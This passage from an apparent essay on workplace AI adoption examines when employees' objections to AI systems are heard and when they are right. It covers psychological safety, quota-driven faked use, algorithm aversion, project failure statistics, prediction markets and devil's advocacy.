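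The gap between executives and employees is also smaller than it looks. If three in ten employees felt unsafe, as many as seven in ten may have felt safe, so an executive who was thinking of the typical employee was right. That executive would still be wrong to dismiss the minority, because if only a few people have noticed a flaw, it matters a great deal whether they feel able to report it.

Fear also affects senior people. *Creating psychological safety in the AI era*, published by beSpacific, summarises a survey of 500 business leaders by MIT Technology Review Insights. In the survey, 73% said they felt safe giving honest feedback at work, but 22% had hesitated to lead an AI project because they might be blamed if it failed.

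Employees who use AI often are well placed to notice its errors, but they may also be among the most afraid of losing their jobs. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports Gallup surveys of US workers from 2023 to early 2026. Those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as infrequent users to think their job would very likely disappear within five years, though only about 3% to 4% of all respondents thought so in most waves. Workers who felt respected or believed their organisation cared about their wellbeing were less worried. The surveys did not measure whether worried workers withheld objections, but these workers have an obvious reason to avoid looking hostile to AI.

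Executives have given employees further reasons to stay silent. In Writer's survey, 77% of executives said that employees who refused to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion or leadership roles, and 60% planned to lay off those who could not or would not adopt AI. An employee who reports that a tool is unreliable can't be sure that management will distinguish reporting a fault from refusing to learn.

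### Usage quotas and faked use

A November 2026 Washington Post article, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), describes employers who require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use. Arvind Karunakaran, a Stanford researcher, told the Post that someone can use many tokens without creating much value. In Karunakaran's research, mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and look for mindless ways to comply.

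In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the queries that staff at a large Chinese medical-device company sent to an internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. The company warned employees the first time they missed the quota and fined them 200 yuan, or about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

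By the end of June, 59.1% of the employees had used the assistant at least once. But of those who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use rose sharply as the monthly deadline approached, and 31% of queries were word-for-word repeats or unrelated to work.

After three months, branches told the chief executive's office that their staff found the quota difficult and time-consuming, and headquarters cut it to 100. Because it announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, only 19 branches switched immediately. Others switched later, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare branches with different quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, but about 26 of those were repeated or off-task, so the number of useful queries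 hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among more than 500 sales employees, but this estimate is less secure than the others because those employees worked in only eight branches.

This is a rare documented case in which employees objected to part of an AI rollout, the people in charge heard the objection and changed their decision, and the results improved. It is also a case of silence, because the employees complained about the workload, and headquarters apparently didn't know how many of their queries were junk. It cut the quota, which was the right change, without looking at the queries. The objection also didn't challenge the adoption of the assistant itself. Even so, a firm that had treated the complaints as resistance to AI would have kept a rule that was reducing its sales.

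Faked use can mislead a firm more than silence does, because it gives executives false evidence that the system is popular. 虎嗅网's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes workers who had to pass off handwritten plans as AI-generated to get them approved. It also quotes an employee who left the AI's errors uncorrected for fear of being dismissed once it had learned the job. Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026) also reports employees lying about how much AI has helped them.

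Employees may commonly overstate their AI skills. In a survey cited in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026), nearly one in three Canadian workers admitted to doing so at work. Two Harvard professors interviewed in *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026) use the term "symbolic adoption" for employees who agree to use a tool and then avoid it. They think people do this because the tool threatens their sense of competence, which suggests that a promise of job security might not be enough to make them candid.

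A firm can drop a usage target without hearing any objection to it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T began to cap employees' AI use as the bills rose, and that Amazon scrapped its AI-use leaderboard.

There is also evidence in favour of compulsory use. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes an online education company whose sales staff made little use of an algorithm for matching teachers with students. In an experiment, the company made some of them use it. The researchers required this only to test the tool fairly, but the staff kept using it after the requirement ended, according to CUHK Business School. Some objections come from people who have barely tried a system, and a short period of compulsory use can correct those objections. It could equally show a sceptic exactly what is wrong with the system,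 but this helps the firm only if it asks staff what they found, which it can't learn from a count of queries.

Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes a law firm in Karunakaran's research where two similar divisions received the same drafting tool. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do, and gave them training and weekly time to explore. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more and lobbied to attend legal strategy meetings. With only two divisions and several differences between them, the study can't isolate the effect of the manager's questions. But the lobbying suggests that employees may ask for more say when a manager asks them what they want.

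### What psychological safety means

The most common advice for overcoming silence is to create psychological safety. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined this as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as asking a basic question, admitting a mistake or criticising a colleague's plan. Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from each other, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors, which helped explain why these teams performed better.

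Psychological safety is different from comfort. A meeting in which colleagues harshly criticize a business case can be very uncomfortable and still be safe, provided that nobody is penalized for it afterwards. A team may also be comfortable only because its members avoid difficult subjects.

Psychological safety also differs from trust, which concerns what a person expects of someone else. A finance director may trust the head of IT to run a project well, yet expect ridicule for asking how the AI model works. Psychological safety concerns how the director expects others to react to the question.

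A psychologically safe team may argue more than others do, and a team can agree because everyone is afraid to differ. A firm that measured safety by how smoothly its AI meetings went could easily rate fearful teams as safer than open ones.

Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 117 studies of psychological safety. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) summarises this meta-analysis as showing that safety predicts information sharing, learning behaviour and creativity. Information sharing is the closest of these to dissent, but much of the information employees share doesn't contradict anyone.

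*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) treats speaking up and staying silent as separate behaviours, since the same employee may raise one concern and withhold another. In this research, which included a meta-analysis, psychological safety was more strongly related to how much employees withheld, while the belief that they could have an effect was more strongly related to how much they spoke up. This fits the distinction between staying silent out of fear and staying silent because speaking up seems futile. A firm that makes it safe to object may remove a reason for silence without giving employees a reason to think objecting is worthwhile.

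### Safety and AI use at a consulting firm

Reich and colleagues tested whether psychological safety predicts the use of AI. They surveyed 2,257 employees of one multinational consulting firm, and 1,256 (about 56%) said they used AI tools at work. These users also reported how often they used the tools and how long they had used them, from less than a month to more than two years.

The researchers measured psychological safety by averaging each person's agreement with 11 statements. Some were about the individual, such as "I feel safe offering new ideas, even if they aren't fully-formed plans." Others were about the team, including whether its members discuss mistakes and raise concerns about plans.

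Employees who felt safer were more likely to use AI. Each additional point on the safety scale multiplied the odds of use by 1.30 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.49). From the average rate of 55.7%, an extra point would raise the share of users to about 62%. But a full point is a large difference, because the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.61. An increase of one standard deviation corresponds to a rise of about four percentage points, to between 59% and 60%. This figure is also more reliable, because the paper gives the top of the scale as seven in one place and five in another.

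Among people who already used AI, psychological safety did not significantly predict how often they used it (a coefficient of 0.08, p = 0.13) or how long they had been using it (0.01, p = 0.86). The results did not differ significantly by seniority, experience or region. Reich and colleagues conclude that safety helps people start using AI, after which habit and the tool's usefulness probably matter more. The result for length of use does not quite fit this explanation. If safety made people readier to try AI, one might expect employees who felt safer to have started earlier, though that would also depend on when each team got access to the tools.

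The researchers acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't establish cause. Feeling safe may lead people to try AI, but using AI successfully at a firm that promotes it may make people feel safer. They also did not account for how useful each person thought AI was, which could affect use independently of safety.

For structured dissent, the larger problem is that the study measured uptake. Suppose two consultants both feel safe. One tries an AI research tool and likes it. The other tries it, finds invented sources, stops using it and tells the partner in charge. The study would count the second consultant as a non-user, even though that consultant did what advocates of psychological safety hope for. If safety encouraged both experimentation and well-founded refusal, the two effects on use would partly cancel out, and the link between safety and use would understate the effect of safety.

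The study measured objections only as part of its safety score. Two of the 11 statements used for the score are that team members raise concerns about plans or decisions and that they seek counterarguments. Because agreeing with these statements raises the score, the study cannot test whether safety leads to objections. Another statement, "I won't receive criticism if I admit to an error or mistake," is closer to measuring comfort than safety, since a safe team may well criticise an error.

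To answer the question, a study would need to measure psychological safety before a rollout and then count the objections that employees raised with people who had authority over it. It would also need to record whether each objection led the firm to change anything, because more objections would not in themselves mean better decisions.

### A team that talks freely but has no route to the decision

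Suppose a claims team of ten people meets every Friday. They talk openly about a new AI system's errors, nobody mocks anyone, and their supervisor joins in. But the executive who bought the system works in another city and has no contact with the supervisor, and the project team's feedback form covers only login problems. The team would still score highly on nearly every statement in Reich and colleagues' scale, including the one about raising concerns.

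Nobody on the team has yet dissented in the sense used here, because the objection has not reached anyone who could act on it. The invented numbers from the first section show how much this matters. Suppose there is still a 0.8 chance that someone knows of a flaw and a 0.25 chance that an objection changes the decision once it arrives. Safety has raised the chance of speaking to 0.9, but the chance that the objection reaches a person with authority is only 0.05. The flaw then leads to a changed decision with probability

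0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.009,

or less than 1% of the time. In the original example, where people spoke only half the time but half of their objections got through, the figure was 5%. For this team, a monthly call with the executive would be worth far more than another workshop on speaking up.

Many employees are probably in a similar position. In a Gallup survey of more than 18,000 US workers, 12% said they had a lot of influence over the adoption of new technology at work and 25% said they had some, while 71% thought they and their coworkers should have at least some. The survey covers technology in general, and workers with little influence may still be able to reach the person who decides.

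The team's openness still helps somewhat. Members can warn each other about the system's typical errors and catch more of them before a customer is harmed. They can also remember an objection and raise it again when someone is ready to hear it, as in the health-care team whose members revived ideas that managers had rejected. However, their workarounds may make the system look better than it is. If the handlers quietly correct every mistake, the executive sees accurate claims decisions and concludes that the AI made them.

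Branches of the medical-device company could take complaints to the chief executive's office, but this team has no such route. A simple one could work. The supervisor could send the executive a monthly list of errors, with a reply required for each item, or the firm could let staff use its whistleblowing channel for serious cases. Psychological safety matters more once such a route exists, because the team must then be willing to tell a powerful stranger what it already says on Fridays, and people who feel safe among ten colleagues may not feel safe doing that.

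## When objections to an AI rollout are right and when they are mistaken

Suppose the claims team gets its list of errors to the executive who bought the system. The executive still has to decide whether the list is a reason to change anything, since the people who did the work before also made mistakes. Objections can improve the firm's decisions only if staff object more often to bad systems than to good ones.

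### What front-line staff see

Someone who handles hundreds of cases sees errors that a person watching a demonstration will probably miss. Suppose an AI system gets 97% of claims right and its errors are random. An executive who watches it process ten claims has a 74% chance of seeing no errors (0.97¹⁰). A handler who checks 200 claims will see about six errors.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how reliably one correct answer from an AI model predicts another. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the same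 five averaged 86%.

Across all the models, about half of this shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Inconsistent answers can discredit an employee who has found a real fault. If a system misreads a certain form one time in three and its sponsor reruns the employee's example once, there is a two-thirds chance that the system will read the form correctly and the complaint will look unfounded.

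The failures were also narrow. When one of the 12 best models got a question wrong, it usually answered the other three questions in that family correctly on every try. A pilot could therefore include many claims similar to the one that goes wrong and still miss the problem. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that made the question different, and either solved a well-known puzzle instead or accepted a false premise. A model could make the same mistake with an unusual claim that looks like a common one, and an experienced handler may know dozens of such claims.

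These results do not show how often AI errs in an office. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is less than the best models managed on a single try. So when an employee shows that a system makes mistakes, the executive still needs to know how many mistakes people make on the same cases.

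Staff may also know that a product is not worth its price. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) includes an interview with a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. The lawyer kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it was easier to steer and gave better results. An IT employee at a manufacturer, quoted in S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), described "constantly pushing the brakes" on executives' AI plans because the products on offer seemed no better than a free chatbot. Both objected to particular products rather than to AI itself. Other objections concern the work itself. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, staff disputed the bank's belief that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls.

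### Algorithm aversion and fear for one's job

People who have just watched an algorithm make a mistake tend to judge it too harshly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a person, sometimes themselves. One task was to forecast how well MBA students would do. Before choosing, participants saw how the model performed, how the person performed, both or neither. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

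A claims handler who sees an AI system make six errors in 200 claims could easily conclude that it is unreliable. But nobody counted the errors when handlers did the work, and they may have made ten in the same number of claims. The firm can find out which makes fewer errors by having handlers and the system process the same sample of claims, and having someone check the results without knowing which came from the system.

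Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise. Experienced staff in an AI rollout similarly bring expertise and compare the system's judgement with their own, so the employees who know the work best may also be the most inclined to underrate the system.

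In later experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. If handlers stop objecting once they can correct the system's decisions, their objection may have been partly about control. They may also be fixing real errors, so the firm should check whether the corrections improve the decisions.

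Participants in the algorithm aversion experiments chose between forecasters, and none of them risked losing a job to the model. An employee who does face that risk may report every error and none of the successes. This is a reason to check the objection rather than ignore it, because the reported errors may still be real. If a claims handler supplies the claim numbers, anyone can look up whether the system got those claims wrong. Because a list of errors doesn't show how common they are, the firm also needs a random sample of claims, preferably drawn by someone whose job does not depend on the result.

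### Objections that go out of date

An objection about what AI cannot do may be right when an employee makes it and wrong a year later. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An employee who said in 2025 that AI could not do one of these projects would almost always have been right, but the same objection would now be wrong about two times in five.

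Evidence about images may be going out of date just as fast. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported that the best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved only 10.6% of a set of visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, while three people averaged 96.1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could answer 90% of the families of visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* without a mistake in 16 answers. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but an insurer that decided against using AI on photographs of damage because of the July result should try a newer model on its own photographs.

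Executives can make the opposite mistake and assume that their firm's system has improved because the best models have, when the firm may be paying for a cheaper model. The weakest of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 69% of the questions correctly on a single try, but got through only 19% of the families without an error. A model's settings also affect its results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got through 35% of the families without an error at low reasoning effort, where it did little reasoning before answering, and 68% at the highest effort.

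An objection about capability needs a date and a test, and "AI can't read our forms" has neither. It would be more useful to say, "On 3 March the system misread 7 of these 50 handwritten forms. I will withdraw the objection when it misreads no more than one." Whoever receives the objection can rerun the 50 forms after each update, several times in case the answers vary. The firm should not give the forms to the vendor, who might tune the system to them. Kelly and colleagues keep about 80% of their questions private for a similar reason.

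### The case for overriding objections

Some chief executives believe it is too risky for a firm to wait for employees who doubt AI. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, decided in early 2023 that generative AI threatened the existence of every technology company, and later came to believe it threatened every company. *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Vaughan reserved Mondays for AI projects and banned customer calls and budget work on those days. The company paid for tools and courses and devoted 20% of its payroll to learning. Some employees flatly refused to take part, and Vaughan also described sabotage. By early 2024, IgniteTech had replaced nearly 80% of its staff.

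Vaughan argues that people learn new skills more easily than they change their beliefs, and that training cannot help a team that does not believe in what it is doing. His staff also had paid time to try AI, and someone who refuses to try a tool has little evidence about how well it works. Waiting also gives competitors time to get ahead. Vaughan was right that AI would improve quickly, and many objections to the systems of early 2023 will no longer apply.

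IgniteTech's chief executive also reports good results. The company launched two AI products by the end of 2024, a year in which its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were nearly 75% of revenue. It can now build a new product in as little as four days. In 2025 he told Fortune that he would do it again, but said of other firms replacing 80% of their staff, "I do not recommend that at all." *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he regretted only that he had not started with the replacements.

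The profit figure is weak evidence that overriding the objectors was right. It comes from Vaughan, with no figure from earlier years or from a similar company that kept its staff to compare it with. Spending less on salaries can also raise a firm's profits, whether or not its AI works. The company's size is also in doubt, since Vaughan puts its revenue in nine figures while Futurism calls it a $26 million firm.

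The technical staff resisted most, raising concerns about what AI could not do. Vaughan complained about this focus, but his complaint does not show whether they were right. They were probably better placed to judge AI's limits than the enthusiasts in sales and marketing, and some of their concerns were probably correct, given how limited AI was in early 2023.

Other people who work on AI adoption explain resistance differently. China Widener, a vice chair at Deloitte, cited the firm's research showing that executives spend 93% of their AI budgets on technology and 7% on helping staff adopt it. This explanation fits IgniteTech less well than most firms, although it is unclear how much training the company gave. Vaughan spoke of one day a week for a quarter, about 13 days, while Stoller writes of a year. Kevin Chung of the AI vendor Writer blamed pressure to succeed combined with tools that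 do not work. Joshua Wöhle, whose company trains workers to use AI, prefers retraining to replacement but thinks it can be kinder to force people through the change. He doesn't blame them for doubting, because the technology industry had made similar promises about blockchain and NFTs, about which sceptical employees turned out to be largely right.

The most serious harm from Vaughan's policy may come later, because IgniteTech looked for people who were "already of the same mind" to replace the objectors. Such a team may carry out a good plan faster, but it is less likely to notice or report that a plan is bad. A short period of compulsory use, like the one at the online education company, can test people's doubts while keeping those people on the team.

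### What the quoted failure rates count

Objectors often say that most AI projects fail. If that is true, an objection to a randomly chosen project would usually be right, and executives would need a good reason to override it. The three most widely quoted failure rates are 95%, 80% and 42%, and they measure different things.

The 95% failure figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by MIT's Project NANDA. In the first half of 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They found that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never evaluated such a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded. For general-purpose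 chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is four in five of those that ran one.

A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little time, or whose benefits nobody mentioned, counted as a failure. The report's headline claim that 95% of organisations get "zero return" is therefore much stronger than its evidence. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the figures come from interviews instead of company records, and that organisations may define success differently.

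RAND, the US research institute often credited with the 80% failure figure, was citing other people's estimates, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear. RAND's own researchers interviewed 65 AI experts about the causes of failure. Such interviews can help a firm avoid common mistakes, but they can't show what share of projects fail or what the original estimates counted as failure.

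In late 2024, S&P Global asked about 1,000 people what percentage of AI projects their organisation had abandoned between proof of concept (an early trial of whether an idea works) and production. At 42% of companies the answer was more than half, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company dropped 46% of its trials. Some of these were surely good decisions, since a trial is meant to show cheaply whether to continue. The survey also leaves out systems that failed after launch, which usually do more damage.

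In S&P Global's survey, respondents with above-average failure rates were 36% more likely to name staff resistance as a concern. S&P Global suggests that these companies explained the value of AI poorly or used it in the wrong places. Resistance may have caused some good projects to fail, but staff also resist projects because they are bad, and the survey data can't show which happened. *The GenAI Divide* leaves the same question open. Its participants rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest barrier to expanding a pilot, followed by concern about output quality.

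A firm deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know what share of projects like its own would do more harm than good if launched. None of the three figures gives that share, and all of them predate the models of 2026.

### When a veto pays

An invented example shows how much that share matters. A firm is considering 100 AI projects. Sixty are good and would each gain it $5 million, while 40 are bad and would each lose it $5 million. If it launches them all, it gains 60 × $5 million − 40 × $5 million = $100 million. Objectors flag 70% of the bad projects (28) and 30% of the good ones (18).

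| Policy | Good projects launched | Bad projects launched | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everything | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Veto half the projects at random | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Veto every flagged project | 42 | 12 | 150 |
| Test every flagged project, at 0.5 each | 60 | 12 | 217 |
| Test every project, at 0.5 each | 60 | 0 | 250 |

The objectors are wrong about 18 of the 46 projects they flag, but giving them a veto still raises the total from 100 to 150. The veto helps only because they can somewhat distinguish good projects from bad ones. A random veto halves the total, so opposition alone doesn't benefit a firm.

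To find out how good the objectors must be, let *b* be the share of bad projects they flag and *g* the share of good ones. A veto on flagged projects avoids losses of 40 × 5 × *b* = 200*b* and gives up gains of 60 × 5 × *g* = 300*g*. It pays only if

200*b* > 300*g*, or *b* ÷ *g* > 1.5.

The objectors must therefore flag bad projects more than 1.5 times as often as good ones. In the example they do so about 2.3 times as often (0.7 ÷ 0.3). If 80 of the projects were good and 20 bad, the threshold would be 4, and the same objectors would do more harm than good. If only 5 were good, the threshold would be about 0.05, and even vetoing projects at random would do more good than harm. Anyone who believes the 95% figure can therefore justify blocking almost anything, so it matters whether the figure is right. The threshold also depends on the size of the gains and losses. If a bad project lost 15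 instead of 5, the threshold would fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

Testing the flagged projects does better than vetoing them because it lets the firm keep the 18 good ones. The test in the table is always right, but even a test that was wrong 10% of the time would yield 194. At a cost of 0.5 per test, the firm should test every project, since the objectors miss 12 bad ones. Their flags become useful when tests cost more. If a test costs between about 1.1 and 2.0, the firm should test only the flagged projects, and above that range it should veto them without testing.

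Testing flagged projects also gives a firm a record of how often its objectors are right. If it vetoes every flagged project instead, it never learns which ones would have worked, so it cannot estimate *b* or *g* for its own staff.

### Prediction markets as a way to score objectors

A firm can also track whose forecasts are right by running an internal prediction market, where employees trade contracts whose value depends on what happens. A contract might pay $1 if an AI claims system has an error rate below 2% on 30 June. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders put the chance at roughly 30%. A claims handler who thinks the chance is only 10% can sell at that price and expect to gain 20 cents on each contract. The handler can do this without arguing with anyone, which may help when people fear the consequences of speaking up.

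*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examined markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. Ford's markets forecast weekly vehicle sales, and their mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 25% lower than that of the company's expert forecaster. With only 78 forecasts to compare, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). At Google, an expert such as the product's manager set ranges for demand beforehand, and the markets' error was 27% lower than that of forecasts derived from those ranges. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Google's experts may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecaster.

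The Google results also show whose judgement to trust. Google's markets were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time, and people who worked on a project, or had friends who did, were more likely to bet on its success. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. In an AI rollout, the most reliable forecasters may likewise be people who understand the work but neither sponsored the system nor expect to lose their jobs to it. Traders who had done well also tended to do well later, so a good record is a reason to take someone's next objection seriously.

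Ford's market, the one most like an adoption decision, did badly. Employees traded on whether proposed features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in focus groups. They greatly overestimated the chances of features on which employees were divided. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could analyse only about the first two weeks of trading, and their other results suggest that markets improve as traders gain experience.

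Small prizes may not keep people honest when their jobs are at stake. Google's prizes came to $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, and an employee who wanted to stop an AI system might willingly lose that much to push the price down. Other traders could profit by betting against such an employee, but only if enough of them took part. A price also doesn't show the reasons behind it, so the firm would still need the handler's list of errors to know what to fix.

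A firm too small for a prediction market can record people's forecasts and score each one by the square of its error, so that lower scores are better. Suppose a handler gives an 80% chance that the system will miss its target, and the sponsor gives 10%. If it misses, the handler scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the sponsor scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. If it meets the target, they score 0.64 and 0.01. One project proves little, but the firm can average the scores over many projects to see whose doubts deserve a test.

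Executives do not always act on accurate forecasts. At Google, traders bet heavily that the company would miss its goal of hiring a senior executive, as it had for six quarters. Management looked into the problem, changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble for a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest that the managers may already have known about the problems and wanted to keep them quiet, or may have worried about creating inside information that would restrict employees from trading the company's shares. Google ran no markets on the results that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

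## Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Scoring forecasts helps a firm decide whose doubts to test, but only if someone has doubts and voices them. When a committee is unanimous, the firm can appoint a member to argue against the plan, as Janis recommended. The Catholic Church began doing something similar in 1587, when it had a "devil's advocate" argue against each candidate for sainthood. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), it dropped the traditional role in 1983 and later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa. Hitchens had already called her a fraud and meant what he said. A firm can likewise appoint a critic or look for someone who sincerely disagrees.

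### Two procedures applied to one proposal

Suppose an insurer's head of operations proposes using an AI system for all incoming claims from January. It would pay simple claims at once, send suspicious ones to the fraud team and pass the rest to handlers.

In the simplest form of devil's advocacy, which the guide *Dialectical Approach* describes, one person studies the plan as a hostile critic, looking for errors and inconsistencies. The decision makers then accept the plan, change it or redo it. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) used a fuller version, in which half of each group criticised the other half's work. For the claims system, it would run like this:

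1. The planners write down their recommendation and the assumptions behind it. They assume that slow sorting is the main cause of delay, that the system will do as well on next year's claims as on last year's, and that handlers will catch its mistakes.
2. The critics write down everything they can find wrong with the plan, without proposing one of their own. They point out that last year had no major storm, and that an honest customer whom the system sends to the fraud team may wait weeks for a decision.
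3. The planners revise the plan to meet the criticisms they consider valid. They keep storm claims with the handlers and have a person check every fraud referral.
4. The critics attack the revised plan, and the two sides repeat the process until both can accept the result.

In dialectical inquiry, the critics have to build a rival plan:

1. The planners write down their recommendation and assumptions, as before.
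2. The other half of the group reverses the main assumptions and builds a complete plan on the reversed ones. If missing documents cause the delay, the insurer should pay for an online form that rejects incomplete claims, and leave the sorting to people.
3. The two halves debate both plans, concentrating on the assumptions.
4. They agree on which assumptions have survived and write a joint plan based on those. The insurer might introduce the form first and pilot the AI system later.

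Cosier pointed out that the basic difference between the procedures is that only dialectical inquiry requires people to specify an alternative. Devil's advocacy can improve the AI system without anyone asking whether the insurer needs one. Dialectical inquiry makes that question hard to avoid, but it takes more work and may produce a rival plan that nobody wants.

### Results against consensus and expert advice

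In the 1986 experiment, groups of business students analysed a company's strategy. Some used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and some discussed the case until they found a plan everyone could support (the consensus approach). Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the group's decision and more eager to keep working together.

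Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, this time with no difference between the two. The managers who used them reconsidered their own assumptions more, but accepted the group's decision less. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted better to the process. A firm that tries devil's advocacy only once, on its most contentious AI project, will probably get worse results from it than a firm that has practiced it.

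Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups with their own members. Groups using either procedure produced better recommendations than their average member had, so the discussion helped, and the result wasn't just due to those groups having abler members.

Nobody carried out the recommendations in these experiments, so we don't know whether the "better" ones would have worked better in practice. The lower acceptance may matter more in a firm than in a laboratory, because the managers who debate an AI system in committee often have to make it work in their own departments.

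Other researchers compared the two procedures with the expert approach, in which people receive an expert's plan and no organised criticism of it. An AI committee is often in this position when it listens to a vendor or sponsor. Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis of the laboratory results found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Schwenk's finding on devil's advocacy similarly.

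Many of the early experiments bore little resemblance to a committee meeting. In a common design, participants learned to predict a quantity from several cues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and questioned whether earlier researchers had implemented the two procedures properly.

Later results do not settle which procedure is better. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports the opposite for final-year business students and experienced managers playing a management game. Dialectical inquiry put their simulated companies in a better long-term position,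 and the players were more satisfied with that procedure. An insurer could reasonably choose dialectical inquiry if nobody has proposed an alternative to the AI system, and the cheaper devil's advocacy if the committee has already compared several alternatives.

### When the dissenter means it

None of these experiments shows how an appointed critic compares with someone who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2001. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come from what listeners believed about the speaker.

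In the first experiment, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing among eight ranges from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the others were pre-programmed. In some groups the messages showed everyone agreeing, and in others they showed one person arguing for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

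Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of the case or of others' comments, and they considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. If the same happened at the insurer, committee members might leave the meeting with new reasons to buy the system they already liked.

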